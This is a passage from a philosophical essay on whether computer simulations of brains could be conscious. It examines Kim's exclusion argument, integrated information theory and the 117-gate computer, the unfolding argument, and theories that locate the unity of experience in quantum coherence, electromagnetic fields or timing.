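McLean's conclusion is narrower than the title of his post suggests. He argues that a simulation we could realistically run on Earth would probably not have the same experience as the brain it copied, but he leaves open whether it would have some other experience. The commenter JBlack objected that even if a perfect replica of one brain is hard to make, that doesn't rule out every conscious emulation. McLean accepted the distinction and said he would make it clearer. If he is right, his argument counts against matching, at least for coarse simulations, but not against hosting.

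Some writers who appeal to leaks doubt that any program would be enough for consciousness. Seth says that his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it. Disproving it would require a further premise, and there are several candidates.

One argument is that the brain does things no digital computer can do exactly. Voltages and concentrations vary continuously, and some systems are so sensitive that a tiny rounding error eventually produces a large difference. But a brain is noisy, and digits smaller than the noise make no systematic difference. A simulation that divided a range of 100 millivolts into steps of a thousandth of a millivolt would need only 17 bits for each voltage. It would still diverge from the original brain, but so would a physically identical brain in a slightly warmer room. Seth himself notes that computers can approximate the overall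 statistics of random processes, though not any particular run.

Another candidate is that the brain's computation must happen in the right kind of physical process. Seth allows that a conventional computer might simulate a mortal computation, but says the simulation would be a different computation. Godfrey-Smith makes a related objection to simulating the brain's oscillations by rapidly writing numbers to a grid of memory addresses. He thinks the machine would need a physical version of the oscillations, with parts that stand in the right relations to one another, and not just relations that map onto those in the brain. This requirement would rule out any ordinary computer, however fine-grained the simulation. It would do so even if the brain's levels were perfectly closed, so the evidence of leaks doesn't support it.

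The same is true of the claim that only a living system can be conscious. Seth's positive case for biological naturalism is that cells continually rebuild themselves, and that the processes behind experience grow out of this self-maintenance. In *Life as Plasmas*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) contrast software with some structures in electrically charged gas. These structures dissolve when energy stops flowing through them, whereas someone can pause a simulation of the gas for a year and resume it without loss. They think that nothing is at stake for a system that can be paused. Anyone convinced by this should deny that a simulated brain is conscious, even if it leaks nowhere. A skeptic will want to know why self-maintenance matters to experience, and a list of the ways ATP affects neurons won't explain that.

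SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) raises a similar problem for Milinkovic and Aru, using a question that the blogger attributes, from memory, to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. The brain also controls movement with the same tangled, energy-saving tissue, yet few people think that only living tissue could control a limb, so why should consciousness be different? Milinkovic and Aru could answer that controlling a limb only requires getting it to the right place, by whatever means, whereas experience may depend on the means. That is reasonable, but it is a claim about experience that the leaks alone don't establish.

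Cao's argument is different because it concerns what other materials can do. She doubts that silicon could perform all the functions of neural tissue, so a functionalist can share her doubts. As *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* explains, Ned Block and others hold that consciousness may depend on the brain's functions and also on the biological mechanisms that carry them out. A sufficiently detailed simulation might answer Cao by performing all those functions, but Block could accept that it did so and still doubt that it felt anything.

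## Whether only one level of a system can be conscious

If only one level of a physical system can host a subject, a simulation could include every detail that affects a brain's behaviour and still not host one. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that the physical state underlying a pain leaves nothing for the pain itself to cause. By the same reasoning, every effect in a computer seems to be caused by its transistors. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, also singles out one level, but not necessarily the finest-grained one.

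### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose the Python program simulates a whole person, who trips and scrapes her knee. The program sends her words to a loudspeaker, which plays "my knee hurts". The obvious explanation is that she said it because she was in pain. Kim had brains in mind, but his argument applies in the same way here:

1. A pain supervenes on a physical state, so the pain can't change unless that state does.
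2. The pain is not identical to the physical state, because other physical states could underlie the same pain.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. An event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets hit someone at once and either would have been fatal.
5. Pains and physical states do not regularly overdetermine behaviour in this way.

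The pain therefore has no physical effects. Kim adds that it has no mental effects either, because causing another mental state requires causing the physical state that underlies it.

Premise 3, which philosophers call the causal closure of physics, means only that physical events never need non-physical causes. This differs from the closure of a level, so the simulated neurons can be a closed level even though the transistors determine everything the neurons do.

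In the computer, the voltages at one clock tick determine the voltages at the next, and eventually the current in the loudspeaker. If the simulated woman's pain is something more than those voltages, there is nothing left for it to cause. The pain still accompanies her report, because it supervenes on the voltages. But she would have said the same words if the pain had felt like a tickle, or like nothing, so the feeling doesn't explain the report. This matters because her reports are most of the evidence we would have that she feels anything.

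Kim himself denied premise 2 for any mental state that we can define by its causal role. If a belief is whatever state plays a certain role, then a particular belief is the physical state that plays the role on that occasion, and it has all of that state's effects. A functionalist can say the same about the simulated pain, which would then be a certain pattern of charge. Kim thought no causal role could capture how a pain feels, so he didn't extend this account to qualia, and he was prepared to accept that they have no effects.

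### Whether neurons would lose their effects too

The premises aren't specific to minds or software. Countless arrangements of ions count as the same neuron firing, so the firing isn't identical to any one of them. The actual arrangement is enough to produce whatever happens next, so the firing seems to cause nothing. Ned Block pointed out in 2003 that if physics has no lowest level, this reasoning would leave no level with causal power.

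Kim replied that wholes have powers their parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can break a glass that none of the table's molecules could break. He held that a property like the table's mass is the property of having certain parts in a certain arrangement, so there is no second cause to exclude. He thought a pain and the neural state beneath it do compete as causes, because both are properties of the same brain.

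This doesn't seem to protect the neuron from Kim's argument. Firing is a coarse-graining of exact arrangements of ions, just as the state of a simulated neuron is a coarse-graining of voltages. If neurons can keep their effects despite this, simulated neurons should be able to as well. Kim's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer brains to computers, although someone who thinks only fundamental physics causes anything could accept its conclusion for both.

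Others reject premise 4. According to the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y, roughly, if intervening to change X while keeping other relevant factors fixed would change Y. If an engineer reset the simulated injury signals to zero, the complaints from the loudspeaker would stop, so the signals are a cause of the complaints. Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that no one can change the higher-level state while keeping the transistors fixed, so the test can't show that the higher-level state contributes anything of its own. Woodward answered that the test shouldn't require this, because it is impossible in principle. We accept that warming a glass of water makes sugar dissolve faster, even though we can't warm the water while keeping the speeds of its molecules the same.

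Stephen Yablo (1992) appeals to proportionality, the idea that a cause should include enough to produce the effect and little that makes no difference to it. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make it peck, but crimson would have worked too, so the triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause. The exact voltages in the computer likewise include many details that made no difference to the woman's words.

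This reply depends on closure. In the closed four-state example, moving the system from a1 to a2 leaves its chance of being in A next at 0.7, while moving it to either b-state lowers the chance to 0.4. Only the coarse state makes a difference to that chance. In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies used cases of this kind to argue that a higher-level cause sometimes excludes a lower-level one, rather than the reverse.

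But the proportional level depends on the effect. The transistors, for example, are a better match for the exact amount of heat the chip gives off. These replies also support only the claim that the functional state has effects. Whether the feeling has them too depends on whether it *is* that state, which someone who doubts that software can host a subject will deny. So although Kim's argument doesn't rule out simulated pain, the replies to it don't show that such pain exists.

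### How IIT scores a system

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) agree with Kim that causes shouldn't be counted twice, but they attribute the effects to a different level than he does. They claim that we, not our neurons or atoms, cause our willed actions, because only something that exists for itself can be a cause in the full sense. They use IIT to work out which things exist for themselves.

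IIT starts from five properties that its proponents think every experience must have. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, list them as intrinsicality, information, integration, exclusion and composition. An experience exists for its subject, is this particular experience, is a unified whole, contains a definite amount and no more, and has parts that stand in relations to one another. For each property they propose a postulate about the physical system, which they state in terms of its power to affect itself. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

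1. Choose a set of units, such as logic gates or neurons, and treat everything outside it as fixed.
2. Put the set into each of its possible states, and record the probability of every next state.
3. Find the past state and the future state that the set's present state picks out most strongly.
4. Cut the set into parts, replace the signals that cross the cut with noise, and measure how much this weakens the set's hold on those two states. Use the cut that does the least damage, and take the smaller of the losses for the past and the future. The result is the system's integrated information, φₛ.
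5. Repeat this for every overlapping set, at every grain of space and time. The set with the highest φₛ is a complex, and it is conscious. Nothing that overlaps with it is.

The search then continues among the remaining units, so a system may contain several complexes that don't overlap. A further calculation finds all the ways groups of units within a complex affect one another. This cause-effect structure is meant to be the experience itself, and the sum of its components' values is Φ, the amount of consciousness.

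A system of two units, A and B, shows the effect of the cut. If each unit takes on the other's present value, the state of the pair determines exactly what it will do next. Replacing A's signal to B with a coin toss makes B's next state a guess, which loses one bit of information. Cutting the link from B to A instead loses the same amount. But if B copies A and A ignores B, there is no link from B to A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing. Since the score depends on the least damaging cut, it is zero. The same is true of any system, however large, with a part that affects the rest without being affected in return.

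### How a coarse scale can win

To compare scales, IIT's proponents group several small units into a macro unit, whose changes of state may each span several small time steps. They then repeat the calculation with macro units. Tononi and colleagues suggest that the best units in the human brain might be minicolumns, clusters of 100 to 1,000 neurons. If so, no experience would exist at the level of single neurons or whole brain regions.

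A coarser description can score higher than a finer one, even though it contains less information. In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and colleagues (2016) showed that this can happen when the fine units are noisy or when many of their states lead to the same result. The reason is easier to see with effective information, a simpler measure that Hoel has used. Take a system with eight fine states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it always stays where it is. If we set the system to each state equally often, knowing which state we chose gives us on average about 0.54 bits of information about the next one. If we group the first seven states together, there are two coarse states, each of which always leads to itself. Setting the system to each of those equally often gives one bit.

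The gain comes partly from the choice of settings. Setting the two coarse states equally often puts the system in the eighth fine state half of the time, whereas setting the eight fine states equally often puts it there an eighth of the time. If we use the coarse test's frequencies at the fine scale, the fine scale also gives one bit. A critic can therefore say that the coarse scale never has more causal power and scores higher only because its test is more favourable. IIT's defenders need each scale to have its own natural test. They choose the uniform one, which sets every state at that scale equally often, because they think a system's power should not depend on how often an outsider finds it in a given state.

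Integrated information theory also restricts what counts as a macro unit. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains that macro units must themselves meet adapted versions of the theory's postulates, so that nobody can build an integrated whole out of parts that lack integration. A real neuron may well meet these requirements, because its membrane, channels and internal chemistry constantly affect one another. The case for a simulated neuron, which consists of bits in memory and the circuitry that updates them, is much weaker.

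### Four gates and a 117-gate computer

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied these rules to a simulation small enough to analyse. They designed a stored-program computer with 117 on-off units to exactly simulate a system of four such units, P, Q, R and S.

In the computer Marshall and colleagues describe, four data registers hold the present states of the simulated units P, Q, R and S. Other registers hold the program, a table of the target's next state from each of its 16 states. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, uses the present state to select the matching entry. Buffers hold that entry until a clock lets the data registers change. The computer takes eight steps to simulate one step of the target, and the simulated units go through the same sequence of states as the real ones for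 as long as both systems run.

The four target units form a single complex with a high Φ for its size, but the computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero. Whatever its state, the computer breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

The wiring explains this. The clock controls when the registers change, but nothing in the simulation affects the clock. Other circuits read the program without rewriting it. These links run only one way, like the one from A to B, and a single such link between two parts of a system reduces the whole system's score to zero. The machine also contains a loop, in which the data registers affect the multiplexer, which affects the buffers, which affect the data registers. But Marshall and colleagues point out that computers funnel their causal interactions through bottlenecks. Cutting a bottleneck does little damage, so a large set of units that depends on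 one gets a low score, and a small, tightly connected group inside it can easily score higher. Once that group counts as a complex, exclusion rules out the larger set.

The bottlenecks also make the calculation feasible. A system of 117 units has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ subsets, even before counting coarser grains, but the wiring allows shortcuts that a more brainlike network would not.

The program makes almost no difference to the computer's cause-effect structure because it consists of stored values. An engineer can make the computer simulate something else by changing some of the 0s and 1s in the table, without changing any connections. When Findlay and colleagues switched to a target that followed Rule 110, a rule for updating rows of cells, the target's cause-effect structure changed substantially but the computer's stayed simple and much the same. They say a larger version of the computer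 could simulate any system to any precision without becoming more integrated. They conclude that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

Chalmers has asked on social media why IIT should rule out consciousness in ordinary computers, when the theory gives some automata a positive Φ and a computer can run any automaton. Campero and colleagues answer that causal power, as IIT defines it, depends on a machine's physical connections, not on what it can run virtually at a higher level.

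One could try to assess the computer at that higher level by treating each simulated gate as one macro unit that changes every eight steps. This level is closed, and its transition table is identical to the target's, so the simulation and the original would get the same score if only the table mattered. But according to Tononi and colleagues, a component that belongs to one macro unit can't also carry the effects of another. All four simulated gates rely on the same multiplexer and clock, which can't belong to more than one macro unit. Marshall and colleagues report that no coarser grain reproduces the target's structure, because the computer's real units don't correspond to the simulated ones and the bottlenecks remain.

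Chandaria and colleagues dispute the conclusion that computational functionalism and IIT disagree about this example. The computer looks up the target's next state in a table, whereas the four gates determine it by acting on one another, so the two systems run different algorithms. A functionalist who locates consciousness at the algorithmic level can accept that they differ in experience. This is a good answer for the example, but it may not help much with uploads. A program could give each simulated gate its own rule and apply the rules in turn, which would be much closer to the target's procedure. The processor would still have a clock, a stored program and shared circuits, and its score under IIT would presumably still be very low.

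Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, had already predicted that a computer running a faithful simulation of a brain "would experience next to nothing". A later version of *Consciousness* compares such a simulation to one of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. That comparison only restates the disagreement about storms and sums. The 117-gate computer is better support because it identifies a physical feature that the simulation lacks. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are, so the missing feature isn't biological.

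### Whether experience rules out other levels

The argument that an ordinary computer can't host a simulated person depends heavily on exclusion, which Tononi and Koch defend by introspection. A person's present experience has certain contents and seems to flow at a certain speed, with each moment lasting perhaps a tenth of a second. Tononi and Koch say that the person has no additional experiences at the same time that flow faster or slower, or that contain only the left half of this one.

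Introspection can support part of this, since it can show a person that their own experience has a definite content and pace. But it can't rule out another subject that uses some of the same neurons at a different grain, because that subject's experiences would not be theirs. A person would expect to find no microsecond-long experience in their own stream of consciousness whether or not another subject had one.

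Tononi and colleagues therefore add the metaphysical principle that, when several possible entities overlap, only the one that exists the most, as measured by φₛ, actually exists. Otherwise, they say, the causal power of a single set of units would be multiplied "for free". They compare this to conservation laws in physics. But counting two levels of a system doesn't add energy or change what happens. A glass of water has a temperature as well as molecules with various speeds, and physicists don't have to choose between them. The principle holds only if subjects differ from temperatures in this respect. Its defenders think they do, because a subject exists for itself and a temperature exists only for an observer, but this doesn't explain why two things that exist for themselves couldn't share parts.

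Exclusion also makes experience depend on events at levels that seem irrelevant to it. Suppose a brain's neurons score slightly higher than the molecules inside them. A drug that made the molecules slightly less noisy could raise their score above the neurons' without changing any spikes. The experience at the level of neurons would then vanish, and whatever replaced it would have a different structure, while the person went on talking as before. Anyone persuaded by the dancing qualia argument will find this hard to believe.

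Kanai and Ma do not use the postulate. A system can meet their conditions at several grains, so more than one grain could support experience. They also allow a machine's state to include a virtual agent and its world, as long as the hardware physically realises them. A defender of IIT can answer that, without a rule for selecting a grain, their theory does not settle how many subjects there are.

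### The unfolding argument

Other critics doubt that anyone could confirm IIT's verdicts. In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and colleagues published *The unfolding argument*, which targets every theory that ties consciousness to a particular causal structure:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing them with what subjects report or do.
2. For any network with feedback loops, there is a network without loops that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, at least for a limited time.
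3. The two networks therefore give the same reports in every experiment.
4. IIT gives the network without loops a φₛ of zero, so it implies that the two differ in consciousness although no report could ever show it.

They conclude that such theories are either false or beyond the reach of science.

Unfolding replaces each unit with a series of copies, one for each moment. In the two-variable machine, the registers *x* and *y* would become a long series of gates, *x*₀, *y*₀, *x*₁, *y*₁ and so on, each of which acts on later gates only once. An unfolded version of a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, updated every millisecond, would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ units to run for one hour.

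IIT's proponents accept the second premise. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* states that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour a conscious one can. But the proponents reject the conclusion because they don't think reports from exotic machines are the right test. Marshall and colleagues argue that scientists should test the theory on healthy adults, whose consciousness isn't in doubt, and then extend it to machines to the degree that it succeeds. Biologists reason similarly about extinct animals, but they can check their methods on many cases, whereas everyone who can report an experience has the same kind of brain.

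Kanai and Ma reply that unfolding preserves only a system's outward behaviour. In the original system, an experimenter can hold the *y* register at 0 with one intervention. In the unfolded circuit no single part plays the role of *y*, so the same change requires a separate intervention on every copy. Scientists could therefore detect the difference by examining the two systems. This answers the charge that the difference is undetectable, but it doesn't show that the difference affects experience, which Kanai and Ma leave open.

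Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that many theories based on function, as well as IIT, fail to be both falsifiable and non-trivial. If he is right, a functionalist who uses the unfolding argument against IIT may face a very similar objection. The problem still makes it hard to know which level of a machine is conscious, because a report from the loudspeaker would be the same whichever level had the experience.

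### Twin Tononi

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) applies to IIT the thought experiment of gradually replacing neurons. Tiny devices in Tononi's brain pass each neuron's signals to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back the result. Once two connected neurons are both simulated, the computer also simulates the link between them. Physical feedback gradually disappears, and Φ falls to almost nothing. Shanahan calls the resulting person Twin Tononi. Twin Tononi behaves exactly as Tononi would have, so he defends IIT and insists that he is conscious.

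Someone now shows Twin Tononi a scan of his own head. He could refuse to believe it, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up the view that simulated brains feel nothing. Shanahan expects him to choose the last, since the real Tononi says his own consciousness is the one thing he is certain of. The real Tononi would have to reply that his twin is wrong.

Shanahan then imagines torturing the twin and switching the biological neurons back on with the twin's memories in place. According to IIT, nobody suffered. Tononi could accept this and complain only about the horrible memories. So Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memories erased before the switch back, and predicts that even IIT's most committed supporter would refuse. He is probably right, but someone 95% confident in IIT would also have good reason to refuse, so a refusal wouldn't show that they secretly rejected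 the theory.

Shanahan's more serious objection concerns self-knowledge. Nobody calculates their own Φ before declaring that they are conscious. Tononi and his twin make the same declaration through matching causal chains, and a high Φ plays no part in either, so it is hard to see how Tononi's certainty could be better founded than his twin's. This is awkward for a theory that takes its axioms from introspection, because the twin would write down the same five axioms and find them equally undeniable.

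A defender can reply that Tononi's evidence is his experience, not the process that leads him to talk about it, so the twin says the same sentence without having that evidence. This position is consistent, but it implies that the feeling makes no difference to what the person says about it. Kim's argument raised the same problem for simulated pain. Tononi and colleagues would answer that the conscious complex causes the words in the biological brain, while many small things cause them in the computer. This answer works only if we already accept their view of what counts as a cause.

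### The evidence for IIT

IIT does explain some facts about the brain. Tononi and Koch note that the cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it don't report any loss of consciousness. Its circuits are modular and mostly one-way, which should give them low scores. The theory also led to the perturbational complexity index, a clinical measure that distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients well. Doctors apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex and measure how complex the electrical response is. But the index doesn't measure φₛ, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain, and other theories can accommodate both findings.

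In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial test of IIT and the rival global neuronal workspace theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. As IIT's supporters had expected, some areas at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as an image was visible, but the sustained synchrony they had predicted between areas in that region didn't appear. The workspace theory also did badly, because the prefrontal cortex showed little of the expected burst of activity when the images disappeared. IIT remains contentious. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called it pseudoscience.

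The success or failure of either theory in this experiment bears little on exclusion, which would need a different kind of test. Marshall and colleagues say that the grain with the highest φₛ in the brain should match the finest detail and shortest intervals that people can perceive. They also predict that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they *could* fire, so disabling them should alter experience even though no neuron's activity changes. Maudlin thought it absurd that jamming Olympia's idle machinery could affect experience, but IIT implies that something similar is true of a brain. Confirming both predictions would make the theory's treatment of scale and physical connections much more credible, but it wouldn't show that a second subject can't exist at another grain, since that subject wouldn't be the one giving the reports.

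Under exclusion, a simulated person exists only if her level scores higher than every other level and every overlapping group of parts. On conventional hardware, her level appears to score lower than tiny complexes like those in the 117-gate computer. A computer large enough to simulate a brain would probably contain an enormous number of these complexes, not a single rival mind in its transistors. Dropping exclusion between levels might not be enough to make the simulated person conscious, because the simulated gates also fail IIT's test for macro units. But someone who rejects that test too can keep the rest of the calculation and find the simulated gates just as integrated as the real ones, since at their own level the two have the same table of transitions.

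## Whether separate operations can form one subject

Even if no level of a computer excludes the others, the computer might still contain no simulated person, because nothing would join her experiences together. A program runs as a series of small, separate events, such as transistors switching. Someone at a football match, by contrast, can see 22 players, hear the crowd and feel the cold as parts of a single experience. Some philosophers and researchers argue that separate events could never form such an experience, whatever program they carry out.

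### Binding and boundaries

Different groups of neurons respond to the colour, shape and movement of a ball, yet we see one red, round, moving ball. The binding problem is to explain how this happens. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce distinguishes local binding, which joins features into objects, from global binding, which joins everything a subject experiences at a moment. Binding can partly fail. People with simultanagnosia see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia can't see motion.

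Part of the problem is computational. A brain or robot has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape, and a program can do this by storing the two in the same record. But storing "red" next to "round" doesn't obviously explain how anyone experiences them together.

The boundary problem is to explain where one subject ends. Gregg Rosenberg described it in detail in 1998, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, complain that few researchers have addressed it since. If neurons form one subject because they affect one another, it is unclear why the subject stops at the brain, which also exchanges signals with the gut, with a keyboard and with other people. A theory has to explain why experience has a boundary at all, and why that boundary surrounds something the size of a person rather than a cell or a city. It also has to explain why we don't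 share our neighbours' experiences, and how the boundary stays roughly in place from moment to moment. Integrated information theory addresses the problem with its exclusion postulate, so anyone who rejects that postulate needs another solution.

### Pearce's argument

Pearce argues that no program on an ordinary computer can produce a subject. He explains why in an interview with Vinding (2021), *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

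1. A person's experience at a given moment is unified.
2. Physics describes everything that exists, and a mind is a physical state under another description. Large systems have no properties that physics couldn't in principle derive.
3. A unified experience must therefore be a unified physical state, not a collection of separate ones.
4. An ordinary computer is a collection of separate states. Its bits have to stay distinct, or the program wouldn't run.
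5. Describing the collection at a higher level doesn't unify it physically.
6. So no program on such a computer produces a subject.

Pearce asks us to imagine replacing every 1 and 0 in a program with a "pixel" of experience. The program would run as before, but he thinks the result would be a "micro-experiential zombie", a huge number of pixels with no one who experiences them all. Faster or more complicated code wouldn't help, because the pixels would still be separate. Vinding adds the example of lighthouses that exchange signals across hundreds of kilometres, and finds it hard to believe they could form one mind.

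A critic might answer the fifth step by pointing out that a video game character looks nothing like the code that produces it, and nobody finds this mysterious. Pearce replies that the character is unified only in the player's mind, since the screen contains nothing but pixels. This is a good reply about how the character looks, but the character can also pick up a sword and lose a fight while nobody is watching. Those facts depend on the program's causal structure, not on a player's perception, and a functionalist thinks the unity of experience does too.

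Much of the support for the third step comes from a form of panpsychism, the view that experience is a basic feature of the physical world. According to Pearce, physics describes how things behave and relate to one another, while experience is what they are in themselves. He prefers to call this "non-materialist physicalism", because he takes panpsychism to add experience to matter as a second kind of property. If physical things are made of experience, we can reasonably expect a unified experience to be a unified physical thing. A materialist who thinks experience is something a brain does has less reason to expect this, because one process can consist of many separate events, as digestion consists of many separate chemical reactions.

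Pearce also says that computers would be zombies if their parts had no experience. But he thinks materialism can't explain consciousness in brains either, so his argument gives a materialist no more reason to doubt that computers can be conscious than to doubt that brains can.

### Quantum coherence

Brains seem to face the same objection as computers. Neurons are separate cells, and a typical chemical synapse leaves a gap of 20 to 40 nanometres between them. Pearce argues that firing together wouldn't unite them, just as pricking many people with pins at the same time wouldn't create one giant mind in agony. He suggests that quantum coherence unites them.

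In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a single state that combines several alternatives. An electron's spin, for example, can be in a combination of up and down. The state is coherent while the alternatives keep a definite phase relation, which lets them interfere with one another like waves. Contact with the surroundings soon scrambles this relation, a process called decoherence. Pearce proposes that each moment of experience is a coherent superposition involving the neurons that process the features we experience together. Such a state would be an individual thing, so it would satisfy his third step.

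The main objection is that coherence doesn't last long enough. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions of neurons would decohere in 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds. Perceptions and thoughts take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so even the longest-lived superposition would last only about a trillionth as long as a 100-millisecond thought.

Pearce accepts that the times are roughly right and concludes that the mind runs at between 10¹³ and 10²⁰ frames a second. He compares it to a film, which seems continuous at 24 frames a second. But a film seems continuous because the viewer's brain responds slowly, and Pearce agrees that there is no inner viewer watching the mind's frames. It is also hard to see what could happen within a frame, since an ion takes about ten billionths of a second to pass through a channel in a neuron's membrane, 100,000 times longer than the longest frame.

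Another difficulty is what the superposition would contain. When someone sees a red ball, the neurons for red and for roundness both fire. They can fire together without being in a superposition, which would combine alternatives, such as one neuron both firing and staying silent. Entanglement can link separate parts, but decoherence also entangles the brain with its surroundings. If entanglement were enough for unity, the subject would extend beyond the skull. Pearce therefore needs coherence to mark the subject's boundary, and it isn't clear why coherence would distinguish waking from dreamless sleep. He thinks a brain in dreamless sleep is effectively just a collection of neurons, but the collisions between ions and water molecules that destroy coherence continue in both states.

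Pearce stresses that his proposal is a conjecture and describes an experiment that could refute it. Researchers would grow a network of neurons in a dish and train it to recognise several kinds of input. They would record which feature-detecting neurons fire together for each input, then look for interference between the parts of any superposition. He lists three possible results:

- There is no interference, or it deviates from what standard quantum mechanics predicts. His assumption that quantum mechanics applies unchanged to brains would then be false.
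- There is interference, but it has no useful relation to what the network recognises. The superpositions would then be noise.
- The interference involves exactly the neurons that fire together when the network recognises the input. This is his prediction.

Nobody can do this yet. Physicists have shown interference with molecules and clusters of up to thousands of atoms, while a single neuron has about 10¹⁴ atoms and has to stay warm to work. A match would be a very surprising discovery, but it wouldn't show that anyone experienced the superpositions. A negative result would also be a problem for Pearce's case against computers. If neurons are separate in the same way as bits, his third step implies that human experience isn't unified. Since he is certain that it is, he would have to reject a premise, and he says he would give up physicalism. A functionalist would suggest giving up the third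 step instead, which would remove the objection to computers.

### Electromagnetic fields

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute shares Pearce's doubts about digital computers but looks for unity in electromagnetic fields. Charged particles moving through neurons produce these fields. A field extends continuously through space, so some theorists think it automatically unites the activity of the neurons that produce it. But the field has no obvious edge, because it weakens with distance without ever stopping.

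Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the field's topology sets the boundary of a subject. Topology concerns features that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a loop is closed. Twisting a long balloon divides it into separate chambers, although the rubber remains in one piece. Similarly, they suggest, field lines in the brain might close up and form temporary pockets, each of which would be a subject. A typical pocket might be a few centimetres across and last a few milliseconds.

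On this account a brain might contain billions of brief subjects. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that only one pocket at a time encloses activity from the brain's immediate memory, so only that series of pockets has a sense of lasting through time.

They see an advantage in topology because observers moving at different speeds agree about it. According to special relativity, such observers can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous, which is a problem for any theory that unites neurons by exact synchrony. At everyday speeds the disagreement is tiny. For two people walking past each other, it is a few billionths of a billionth of a second for events on opposite sides of a brain, so a theory that requires only approximate synchrony can ignore it.

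*Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2022) also explains why evolution might have used such fields. If we place three pegs between two plates and dip them in soapy water, the film contracts into the shortest network that connects the pegs. It does this as a whole, without calculating lengths one by one. Gómez-Emilsson thinks fields in the brain do something similar, and that a digital simulation could approximate the result without having the unified state.

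The best evidence for this view is that the brain's fields affect its neurons, as the experiments on slices of rat cortex showed. A field could therefore contribute to behaviour, but this doesn't show that it unites experience. *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness* (Strupp, 2024) defends a related theory and treats the field's decisive role as not yet demonstrated. Nobody has found a suitable pocket in a brain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose modelling the brain's fields in detail, searching the model for closed structures, and disrupting those structures with electromagnetic pulses. They predict that disrupting the right structure would make the person's experience briefly disappear, rather than just change its content.

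Existing evidence raises doubts. The magnetic field that a brain produces outside the head is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. If only the total magnetic field counted, the Earth's field would probably open most of the brain's loops, and an MRI scanner would certainly do so. Yet patients in scanners stay conscious. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy could answer that only fields in a certain range of frequencies matter, but they would then need to explain why that range sets the boundary.

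An ordinary chip also produces electromagnetic fields. Under Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's theory, any pockets that formed in these fields would be rudimentary subjects. But the pockets' shapes would depend on the chip's currents and wiring, not on what the program represents, so none of them would be the simulated person.

### Moments computed in pieces

A serial computer's operations are separate in time as well as in space. If each neuron needs an update every simulated millisecond, a processor that handles a billion updates a second would take nearly three hours to simulate a tenth of a second of a human brain's activity, roughly one moment of experience. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) recalls William James's description of the present as a saddle with some breadth, not a knife edge, and takes up Husserl's view that each present includes what has just passed and what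 is about to come. The question for a serial computer is whether such a present can span those hours of separate steps.

In *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett describes the world as a stack of abstraction layers. Hardware interprets software, and physics interprets hardware, so hardware is just another layer. He calls theories that treat a mind as disembodied software "computational dualism", because what software does depends on whatever runs it. Bennett thinks experience can be purely functional and still depend on the layers below, since two systems can match at one layer and differ underneath.

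Timing is one such difference. Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, treats an experience as a set of ingredients that must all be true of the system. His main proof concerns the order of two claims. If it was rainy and sunny at the same time today, then it was rainy at some time and sunny at some time. But the reverse doesn't follow, because the rain might have stopped before the sun came out. In symbols, with ◇ meaning "at some time in the window",

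◇(*p* and *q*) implies ◇*p* and ◇*q*, but not the other way round.

Bennett describes two possible views of experience, Chord and Arpeggio. Under Chord, all the ingredients must be present together at some instant in the window, while under Arpeggio, each can be present at a different instant. He defines a system's concurrency capacity as the largest number of contributors that can be active at once. Chord implies that a system can't have an experience that requires *n* active contributors if its capacity is less than *n*, however long the window. If Chord is right, adding a virtual machine that broke one parallel step into many serial ones could therefore end an experience even if every simulated spike stayed the same.

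Whether a serial computer fails this test depends on what counts as an ingredient. Suppose a simulated moment consists of seeing red, hearing a note and feeling an itch, and the processor computes these one after another.

| Step | What the processor computes | What memory holds for this moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Red |
| 2 | The note | Red, the note |
| 3 | The itch | Red, the note, the itch |

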